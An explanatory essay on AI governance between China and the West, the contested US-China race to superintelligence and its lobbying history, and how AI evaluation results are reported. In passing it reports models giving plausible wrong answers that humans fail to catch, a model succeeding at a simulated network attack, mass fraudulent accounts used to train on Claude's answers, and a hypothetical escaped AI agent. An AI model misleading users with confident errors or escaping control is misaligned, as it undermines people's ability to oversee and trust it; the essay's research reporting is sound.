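- **Privacy.** Many Westerners assume that China does not care about data privacy. In November 2019 the Chinese government banned 100 apps for violating privacy standards. Chinese observers make the opposite mistake of treating the United States as typical of the West, and so miss Europe's different privacy laws.
- **Social credit.** Western media have described a single score for each of China's 1.4 billion citizens. The system was really a patchwork of separate schemes, with most scores coming from financial institutions. The authors still thought there were likely to be genuine reasons for concern about it.
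- **Spending.** Widely reported American figures for China's public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

Their most revealing example is a mistranslation of China's 2017 plan, which aimed to make the country "a primary AI innovation center of the world" by 2030. Some English versions changed this to "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, then told an audience that by 2030 the Chinese would "dominate the industries of AI", and added that their government had said so. Even Hagendorff, who opposes describing AI development as a race, reported in 2019 that China claimed it would be the "world leader in AI" by 2030.

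Even in a better translation, the plan calls on China to take the strategic initiative in international competition over AI. A ban on privacy-violating apps also does not limit what the state itself may collect. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged deep disagreements about the relationship between individuals and the state, and about how closely civilian and military work should be connected. They wanted to clear up the mistakes first so that people could see where those disagreements were. That is sensible, but it might occasionally reduce trust, for example if an American who stopped believing in a single social credit score learned about surveillance of the Uighurs instead.

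### Agreeing on practice before principle

"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" argued that China and the West could cooperate without first settling their philosophical differences, by making the kind of incompletely theorised agreement that Stix and Maas recommended a year later. Buddhists, for example, give the individual a much smaller place in the universe than many Western philosophers do, but can arrive at many of the same human rights.

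The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong objected that norms with no shared justification may become too "thin" to require anything. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues replied that a norm is more robust when people can defend it from several traditions. Their reply depends on each side understanding the norm in the same way. The Beijing AI Principles of 2019, like many Western documents, call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", but governments may weigh privacy against security very differently.

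"Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance" (2020) argues that only some uses of AI need the same rules everywhere. Countries may reasonably make different trade-offs in health care. A common rule matters more for military AI, where automated systems could escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene, and for systems built in one country and used in another. People from different cultures would need to work together to decide which subjects need a common rule.

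Most of their recommendations were for universities. They wanted researchers from different regions to design projects together, for example by comparing what people in each culture hope for and fear from AI. They also asked for high-quality translations of important papers and policies, preferably several translations of each document. Chinese researchers can usually read English, but few Western researchers can read Chinese.

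The authors recommended that major conferences move between continents, since travel costs and visas keep many people away. One leading machine learning conference planned to meet in Ethiopia in 2020, which would have been the first such meeting in Africa, but the pandemic forced it online. Finally, the authors recommended joint programmes and exchanges for doctoral students and young researchers. They knew of only one international fellowship devoted to AI ethics and governance.

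These measures are cheap and would be useful even if governments never agreed on anything, but they are slow. A student who joined an exchange in 2020 might not advise a minister until the 2030s. The researchers thought an early start was necessary because building international agreements could take decades. Most experts then expected transformative AI to be decades away too, but many forecasts now put it much sooner.

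### Interests and power

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argued that networks of experts have influenced powerful states before. American and Soviet specialists developed a shared understanding of nuclear arms control during the Cold War, and scientists helped to coordinate the national policies that protected the ozone layer. The researchers were answering the objection that the United States and China already understand each other well enough, and that neither will stop pursuing military superiority and the profits from AI because its researchers have read better translations. Ó hÉigeartaigh made the same point to Noema for *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, citing the Pugwash conferences, which Rotblat helped to found after leaving the Manhattan Project. Scientists from both sides kept talking there when their governments barely trusted each other.

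Their examples from AI are weaker. They cited Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, but the company later dropped its pledge not to build weapons. They also cited the campaign to ban autonomous weapons, which 28 countries had backed. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel opposed a ban, and China wanted to ban the use of such weapons but not their development. They cited the treaty banning nuclear weapons as proof that countries can agree without sharing a philosophy, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

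Arms control is a better precedent because the two sides had opposing interests and still reached agreements. Each wanted to win, but neither wanted an accidental nuclear war or unlimited spending on missiles. Experts could help the governments see this common interest and work out how to check compliance, but they could not have created the interest themselves. The same is probably true of AI. Academics can prepare an agreement that both governments have some reason to want, but they cannot make either government accept one that it thinks would weaken it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues partly conceded this, saying that power and political tension needed much more research and would limit what academic initiatives could achieve.

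The academic contacts continued. CFI organised a workshop in 2021 with the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Tsinghua University, according to the International Research Center on AI Ethics and Governance's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). On 9 December 2022, two months after the American export controls on chips began, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng chaired another workshop. CSER's *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) describes it as building on their paper.

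## Whether the United States and China are racing to superintelligence

When Ó hÉigeartaigh and Yi Zeng's workshop met in December 2022, ChatGPT was nine days old. The race narrative had mostly concerned AI in general, but American officials and executives now talked increasingly about reaching AGI or superintelligence before China did. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this newer story is largely untrue. His argument makes four claims:

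1. The narrative gives China a specific aim, which is to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world for good.
2. There is little evidence that China has this aim.
3. The story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom benefit from it.
4. If Americans act on the story, they may frighten China into a race it had not planned to join.

The United States and China do compete, and in an article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, call their rivalry inevitable for now. But two countries can compete to sell robots and medical software for decades without either seeking a machine that would end the competition. For Ó hÉigeartaigh, a race requires at least two competitors who are trying to win. He thinks there is a real race to AGI, but that most of the competitors are American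 companies racing each other.

Ordinary competition is a good reason to fund research and guard trade secrets, but only a race to superintelligence makes six months of extra safety testing look like a gamble with national survival. Ó hÉigeartaigh admits that the two get mixed up in practice, because officials who think superintelligence is a fantasy may still back some of the same measures to stay ahead in an important technology. He worries about governments whose members disagree this much about the stakes, and asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if the people in charge had had wildly different ideas of what the weapons could do.

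### How a short lead might become permanent

The strong narrative depends on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes how believers in the narrative expect such an advantage to arise. AI systems would take over AI research, accelerating the leader's progress so that rivals couldn't catch up. The leader would then use its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as swarms of drones, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, or a shield against nuclear missiles. Finally, it would force everyone else to stop, by threats or by war. This sequence assumes that the leader can control its AI.

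A fixed delay matters more when progress accelerates. Suppose a follower is always six months behind the leader on the same path. If capability doubles once a year, the follower has about 71% of the leader's capability. If automated research makes it double every month, the follower has less than 2%. Nobody can really measure capability on a single scale like this, but the example explains how Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, could write that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the size of the gap matters, since there is no finishing line, and that a China that stayed nearly level would probably keep its power.

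In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that the gap would grow like that. They expect automated research to run into diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, which would give followers time to catch up. They also point out that knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked, but DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It would also be hard to disarm China with cyberattacks, because much of its nuclear arsenal is not connected to any network.

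The o1 example is less reassuring than it looks, because a four-month delay that was harmless at the pace of 2024 would leave the follower with a sixteenth of the leader's capability if capability doubled every month. Arbel and Tokson also concede that countries have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the lithography machines that print advanced chips, where success depends on factories and on skills that nobody can learn from a paper. AI depends on those chips, so part of the American lead may also last.

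Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. The "fiction" in his title refers to a claim about what China is trying to do, so someone who firmly expects a decisive strategic advantage could still agree with him about China.

### What China appears to be doing

According to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, most of China's influential policy advisers are not convinced that AGI is close. They see today's methods as a promising step, but probably not enough. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it in the sense that Silicon Valley does.

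China's official plans mostly fit this description. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu reports in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. Its purpose is to spread AI through Chinese industry, strengthen the economy and cope with demographic change. The country's main planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which changed the world without giving control of it to whoever developed them first.

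The 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does say that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu thinks this cautious wording commits the government to no particular approach. The translation is also uncertain, because the usual Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a rival to the human mind. Still, a phrase in a five-year plan serves as a kind of instruction to many officials, and the AI+ Initiative contained no similar phrase.

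Plans don't show what a government actually does, so Liu also looks at computing power. A state project to build AGI at scale would have to pool a large share of the country's advanced chips, and she finds no concerted government effort to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe policies that do roughly the opposite, increasing the supply of compute and data to firms of every size, and they see no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

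The Chinese government has not centralised the country's compute. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that China is not racing, but Chinese companies could still be racing with their own chips. American companies are racing even though the US government has not centralised its country's compute either.

The figures on investment are harder to interpret. Liu contrasts the roughly $2 billion that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. But Zhipu is fairly small and OpenAI is the best-known American developer, so Alibaba, with its huge cloud business, would be a fairer comparison. Amadori and colleagues cite a much bigger number, a trillion yuan (roughly $140 billion) that the Bank of China announced for AI and robotics. Funding for a whole industry, however, is at least as consistent with a policy of spreading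 AI through the economy as with a race to superintelligence.

Chinese scientists also disagree about what AGI would be. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, think a true AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. An institute with AGI in its name can therefore be working on something quite different from OpenAI's project.

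Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says China has taken this path because spreading AI through the economy suits a country with strong industry and plenty of specialised data. Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips and less capital than their American rivals, so relying entirely on scale would make little sense for them. This explanation is convincing but awkward for critics of the race narrative. If a shortage of chips is one reason China isn't racing, supporters of export controls can claim some of the credit, and China might behave differently with more chips.

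### Chinese steps on safety

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke object to another part of the story that American policymakers hear, which is that China has little interest in regulating AI or discussing its risks. They list several counterexamples:

- The State Council, China's cabinet, has been working on a general AI law since mid-2023.
- A major reform resolution in 2024 proposed an oversight system for AI security.
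- In February 2025 Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the safety institutes of other countries.
- At the 2025 World AI Conference, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan for AI governance that called for global cooperation and common technical standards.

These four steps refute the claim that nobody in China talks about risk, but they are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if caution required sacrifices. A government gives up very little by launching an association, and none of the steps would by itself stop a Chinese company from training a dangerous model.

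The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank with hawkish views on defence, offers a less friendly reading. It argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it catches up. The institute also rejects the comparison between AI and a weapon, and sees AI as a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories and talent. This is close to how Liu describes the Chinese view, though people who agree on that description can still disagree completely about whether to trust China.

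### Companies, secrets and changes of mind

Some evidence points the other way. In 2018 Xi Jinping told China to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). That shows a desire to lead in AI, but not specifically to build superintelligence. Some Chinese companies have more specific goals. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective, and the heads of DeepSeek and Zhipu have also said they want to build it. In October 2025 NBC News reported that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

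*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the NBC report as contrary evidence but still concludes that China is not obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public". Two of its three authors had earlier doubted, in *Against racing to AGI*, that any such race was under way, so the papers should not count as two independent opinions.

Focusing on Beijing's plans understates the importance of companies. The American effort began with OpenAI and its rivals, not with a government decision. If Alibaba came close to AGI, the Chinese government could take an interest very quickly, regardless of its five-year plan.

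Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme to build superintelligence, because a government with one would publish much the same documents as a government without one. The Soviet Union, for example, hid its work on biological weapons. But the data centres for a secret frontier programme would be harder to conceal than a laboratory. Chinese companies also publish the weights of some of their best models, with Beijing's encouragement. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it expected a single model to give it global dominance.

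Openness can end. Reuters reported in 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly in case they revealed confidential information. Governments protect valuable industries this way, and might take the same first step with a military one.

There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state had no crash programme for superintelligence by spring 2026. There is much less evidence about what China's leaders would do if they believed AGI was a year away, and they may not have decided.

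### Who used the narrative, and what they wanted

*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote with Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the race narrative since 2017. Liu's article for Transformer, which draws heavily on the paper, puts what executives, investors and lobbyists said about China alongside the contracts and policies they were seeking. The table gives some of her examples.

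| What they wanted | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Billions in government funding | Sam Altman of OpenAI, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition | Mark Zuckerberg, 2018 | With tighter rules, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors" |
| More military use of AI | Alexandr Wang of Scale AI | China was spending three times more than the United States on AI |
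| Tighter export controls | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | China "could surpass us economically and militarily" |
| Defeat of SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests | A campaign website financed by the investors Andreessen Horowitz, 2024 | The bill would "let China take the lead on AI" |
| Faster building of data centres and looser copyright rules | OpenAI, 2025 | American AI must prevail over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" |
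| Fewer export controls | Nvidia | America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world" |

The story's purpose changed over time. In the first years after China's 2017 plan, technology companies used the story to resist regulation, and defence contractors used it to sell AI to the armed forces. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Liu doesn't show that talk of China won these contracts, and the Pentagon might have bought the products anyway.

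Under President Biden, the main result was export controls on chips. In 2021, a national commission on AI, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt and including many industry insiders, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI. After ChatGPT came out, senior officials began to worry about AGI in particular. They adopted the ideas that it might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate. In 2024, a congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Axios reported in January 2025 that its private conversations with Biden's top officials always came back to China.

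President Trump's administration kept the language but reversed much of the policy. On his first day back in office, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said R1 proved the decision right. Yet the administration was divided about AGI. Another adviser, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction". To Sacks, winning meant the world running on American technology, which is a reason to sell chips abroad.

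The same race has been used to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them to it, so it gives a government very little help in choosing between those policies. Supporting both policies also makes it doubtful that the US government has been racing to superintelligence in any consistent way. It decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which would be strange if it thought it was months from permanent victory or defeat.

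### What the history of lobbying can and cannot prove

The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* similarly calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them government support. But a claim can be true even if the people making it profit from it. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after publishing his warnings, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund doesn't show whether he believed his warnings, because he would have had reason to start it either way.

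A financial motive is a reason to trust someone's word less and rely more on independent checks. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese AGI project is an example. According to the *New Yorker*, which Liu cites, one American official later concluded that the supposed project "was just being used as a sales pitch". If that conclusion rested on intelligence about China, it is much stronger evidence against the claim than the fact that OpenAI wanted money.

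It is also unclear who persuaded whom. Samm Sacks, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told Liu that you can attach the word China to anything in Washington "and you can get it done". That suggests politicians were already eager to hear about a Chinese threat, and companies learned to mention one. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China at AI. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the historian Lawrence Freedman says domestic pressures often drove earlier competitions as much as real military need did.

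The critics have connections too. Hashim edits Transformer, whose main funder is the foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Liu discloses this and still names the foundation among those that seem to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Her account should be judged on its evidence, as should Amodei's and Aschenbrenner's.

### The case for a democratic lead

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner argued that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that superintelligence would soon follow and make every existing army obsolete. He thought dictatorship could become permanent if the Chinese Communist Party got superintelligence first, so he wanted the United States to build a commanding lead. That lead would let it slow down at the most dangerous moment to work on safety without being overtaken. Once China saw that it could not win, Washington would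 offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI and not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

Amodei's version, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), relies more on alliances. A group of democracies would advance quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips, then use both the benefits of AI and their military superiority to win other countries over. He hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies holding the upper hand as they did when the Soviet Union collapsed.

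Neither argument requires China to be racing now. Aschenbrenner expected the Chinese leadership to "wake up" to AGI later, so evidence that Beijing is more interested in factory robots doesn't refute him, though it does weaken the case for haste. If China isn't trying to catch up, the United States can use some of its lead to work on safety at relatively little risk, and on Aschenbrenner's own reasoning it could start straight away. Amodei has since moved some way in this direction by calling for the industry to pace its progress, though he still supports export controls.

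In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the greater the military advantage from superintelligence, the more dangerous it is to race for it. They grant that this advantage would be decisive and that states act rationally to survive. China would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, which would raise the risks of a pre-emptive attack and neglected safety. Winning would also give a government so much power that its country's democracy might not survive.

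Aschenbrenner has partial answers. A large enough lead might discourage an attack, and his proposed deal gives China a reason to wait. But the deal would come only once the United States was clearly going to win, when China would have the most to fear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, and that Aschenbrenner assumed a government that would make safety a priority, which, in the authors' view, the Trump administration has not done.

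*The Manhattan Trap* argues against racing to superintelligence, but not against staying ahead in AI. Arbel and Tokson also accept that an American lead is worth having. They would treat it like a lead in any other major industry, where governments want domestic companies to succeed but still make them follow safety rules.

### How the fiction could come true

Ó hÉigeartaigh's fourth claim repeats the 2018 warning by Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh that talk of a race can create one. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which one side's precautions look like aggression to the other. An American plan to win the AI race looks defensive to Washington but may look to Beijing like a plan to put China permanently under American control.

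One anecdote provides some direct evidence of an effect inside China. Samm Sacks was at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with the statement that the United States is in a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. One Chinese participant said at a meeting there that this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

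The growing Chinese talk of superintelligence fits Ó hÉigeartaigh's prediction, but it could also have arisen because Chinese engineers noticed how good the models were getting. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know why Chinese officials changed their minds. Internal documents would support his prediction if they cited American threats rather than DeepSeek's results or the money to be made.

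The role-playing game Intelligence Rising offers another way to think about how races start. Teams act as governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. They found that races tended to destabilise the imagined world and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached agreements, but these came under strain. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

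The games can reveal consequences that players had not thought of, such as an agreement that seems sound but fails when somebody steals a model, but they are poor evidence of how likely a real race is. The findings are the facilitators' observations, not the results of a controlled experiment. The designers also decide how powerful AI can become and what a lead is worth, and teams will naturally hurry if the first to reach superintelligence gains a great deal. The most serious problem here is that whoever plays China has to imagine what China wants. Players who have heard for years that China is racing will probably race, and an observer could mistake their assumption for evidence of China's intentions.

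### The talks announced in September 2026

In spring 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the United States and China were considering official talks on AI, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. But China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides set November as the deadline for their next exchange.

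The plainer name fits a government that thinks of AI as a general-purpose technology. But according to Reuters, Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of the term "super intelligence", so the name doesn't prove that Chinese officials dismiss the idea. They now have at least a diplomatic reason to say what they think superintelligence means.

Hawks who agree with the National Institute for Public Policy will suspect China of using the talks to slow the United States down. The incident channel is a good way to test that suspicion, because neither country would have to give up any capability to use it. If one country promptly reported an escaped AI agent, the other would learn something useful about the danger and about its rival's honesty. A limit on training would require far more trust, and each government would need a way to check that the other was complying.

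## How AI test results are reported

Claims about which country leads in AI, or whether a model is safe to release, often rest on test scores. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. Researchers run a system on every item, or instance, and score each answer, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong. They then average the scores into an aggregate result, such as 90% accuracy, and often publish little else.

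In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues complained that average test scores hide where a system fails. Five of the sixteen authors were at CFI, and two of those five also belonged to CSER. The others included researchers at Google and DeepMind.

Their main example is a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Testing the same system only on light-skinned faces would have produced a much higher score.

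Averaging scores across tasks also involves deciding how much each task matters. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has more than 200 tasks, and its leaderboard combines them into one score. A simple average gives a task about understanding sport as much weight as one about cause and effect, and researchers seldom explain their choice of weights.

### Two systems that score 90%

In a hypothetical example, a hospital tests two chatbots on 1,000 questions from patients, of which 900 are routine and 100 are about drug combinations that could kill someone.

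| | Routine questions (900) | Dangerous combinations (100) | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 810 right (90%) | 90 right (90%) | 900 right (90%) |
| System B | 895 right (99.4%) | 5 right (5%) | 900 right (90%) |

The averages are identical, but System B gets 95 of the 100 most important questions wrong.

The averages would also change with the mix of questions, because a system's expected accuracy is the average of its accuracy on routine questions and on dangerous combinations, weighted by the share of each. On a ward where half the questions are about dangerous combinations, System A would still score 90% and System B would score 52%. In a clinic where only 1% are, System B would score 98.5% and look better than System A, but System B would be just as dangerous as on the ward to any patient who asked about a bad combination. Even an average based on a realistic mix of questions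 can therefore mislead when some mistakes are much worse than others.

### Breakdowns and instance-level results

Burnell and colleagues' first remedy is to break results down by features of the tasks that might affect performance, as the table does. They cite an AI system that outperformed six radiologists overall at breast cancer screening but missed several cancers that all six found. A hospital that saw only the overall result might replace its radiologists with the system, although the breakdown is a reason to use both.

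Their second remedy is to publish instance-level results, meaning the system's output and score on every item. Other people can then look for patterns that the developer missed. If the chatbot's developer had sorted the questions only by length, a pharmacist with the full results could label the ones about drug combinations and find the problem. Instance-level results can also show that a system succeeds for the wrong reason. One image classifier seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses, but it relied on backgrounds and watermarks that named the source of the picture.

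Benchmarks would have to change too. A test with only two questions about drug combinations could not reveal System B's weakness, however carefully anyone analysed it. The article therefore recommends that designers systematically vary the important features of the tasks and label each item.

Categories with few questions can produce false patterns. If a system gets 5 out of 10 questions right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Researchers who check twenty irrelevant features at the usual 5% significance threshold should expect about one false alarm. Burnell and colleagues recommend using many varied items, choosing the features in advance where possible, and correcting for the number of comparisons.

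In a 2018 analysis, only 4% of papers from leading AI venues fully reported their results. Researchers get little credit for the work of preparing the data, and they fear that others will find flaws or publish a follow-up first. But fuller reporting is possible, since the developers of HELM, a benchmark for language models, have released the results of a variety of models on each test item.

Reporting was still inconsistent three years later. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) says that readers often cannot trace an aggregate claim to the evidence behind it, and proposes a standard record that would explain how evaluators combined their results. Government testers have begun to publish advice on reporting, including *What information should AI evaluators share?* from ISED, Canada's industry ministry. Melanie Mitchell, one of the 2023 authors, told the Santa Fe Institute that new publication practices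 would not be enough, because so much AI development happens in industry. She suggested that products using machine learning might need regulatory approval, as medical products do.

### Errors on easy questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in Valencia and Cambridge used a detailed breakdown of test results to study 32 language models from 2020 to 2023. They tested ten of OpenAI's GPT models, ten of Meta's LLaMA models and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. Some were "raw" models, while developers had "shaped up" the others with further training, for instance to follow instructions or to give answers that people preferred.

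The models did tasks in five domains, and the researchers chose a measure of difficulty for each:

- For addition, they counted how many times a person would have to carry a digit.
- For anagrams, they counted the letters.
- For questions about the largest city within a given distance of another, they used how little known the city was.
- For science questions, they used human judgements of difficulty.
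- For tasks such as reformatting a list or changing a timetable, they combined the length of the text with the amount of editing needed.

The researchers then asked people how hard they expected the items to be, and converted every measure to a scale from 0 to 100 showing the percentage of people expected to fail. Most participants were not experts, so an item rated as hard might be simple for a chemist. The researchers gave the models each item in 15 wordings and sorted the responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which included refusals and outputs that did not answer the question.

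Larger and shaped-up models gave more correct answers, and all the models did worse as difficulty increased. But no model family became dependable on easy items, and no LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest ones right. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. A user who has seen a model solve a hard problem will naturally trust it with an easy one, but the model may get the easy one wrong.

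The shaped-up models also avoided far fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers instead. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and it rarely increased much as questions got harder. Much of the early models' avoidance was text that could not pass for an answer rather than wise caution, but a user could at least see that it was useless.

In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they could recognise as hard. Both the models and the people checking them made few errors only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where the answers are simple to verify. Zhou and colleagues concluded that relying on human oversight of these models is hazardous where the truth is critical.

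Their title calls the newer models "less reliable" because people could not easily predict or spot the models' mistakes. The newer models were still right more often, and their answers depended less on the wording of the question.

It is unclear whether models in 2026 show the same pattern. The study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques, and the leading models now do both. Two medical studies from 2026 give partial evidence:

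- *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found nearly perfect scores, with the errors concentrated in questions that involved reasoning about probabilities or science that was still changing. That is a more predictable pattern than the one Zhou and colleagues found, though in a narrow subject.
- *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each as tools for automating medical assessment. Several were flawless whenever they finished the task but failed completely on at least one run, so a single test could have ranked them among the best.

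Neither study compares the models' errors with how difficult people expect the questions to be, so neither shows whether models still get easy questions wrong. The second study suggests, though, that a model can still be unreliable even when its accuracy is high.

### Six kinds of evaluation

Evaluators also report different things depending on what they want to find out. In *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), Burden, Tešić and two colleagues, all at CFI, reviewed more than 125 papers and sorted them into six approaches.

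| Approach | Typical question | Typical report | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Which system does best on a standard test? | An average | 72 |
| "Evals" for safety | Can someone make the system do something harmful? | The worst cases found, sometimes with averages | 13 |
| Construct-oriented | What underlying abilities explain the results? | How performance varies with features such as difficulty | 15 |
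| Exploratory | Is a particular hypothesis about the system's behaviour right? | Averages and close inspection of outputs | 18 |
| Real-world impact | What changes when people use the system? | The average effect, often compared with people working alone | 4 |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | What performance can engineers guarantee? | Limits on how badly the system will behave | 10 |

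A few papers fit more than one approach, so the review counts them more than once. It also chose papers for variety, so the table is only a rough guide to how common each approach is.

Researchers using these approaches could report different results for System B and all be right. A benchmarking team would report a score of 90%. A safety team would report the fatal advice it had obtained, and would care little how often the system handled routine questions well. Researchers studying real-world impact would test whether pharmacists made fewer mistakes with the chatbot than without it.

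The same term can describe tests with different purposes. A developer or regulator may use "capability evaluation" to mean a check on whether a model is safe to release, while a business may mean a test of whether it can automate a job. The EU AI Act uses "evaluation" both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. A company that says only that it has evaluated a model therefore leaves unclear what it tested for.

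Burden and colleagues also help to narrow the criticism of averages. An average suits someone choosing software to sort pet photographs, but a single success can matter more when the skill is dangerous. For example, Claude Mythos Preview completed the British institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark and measured both scores. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, how much of its earlier work the model can use. The score depends partly on how many actions a model takes compared with people, so 62.7% does not mean that the model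 solved 62.7% of the games.

The Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and Astra had to rely on notes it saved. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed. ARC Prize says the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model performs with its maker's tools.

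OpenAI had argued for the second kind of test in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped its oldest history once the record became too long. Changing both settings raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its argument is reasonable because its own products use the changed settings.

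Comparing scores from different harnesses causes confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol's score.

Astra's two scores came from different reasoning settings as well as different harnesses. The first used the maximum setting and the second used "high". With both harnesses on "high", the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. More reasoning did not always raise the score. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none" and 17.5% on "low".

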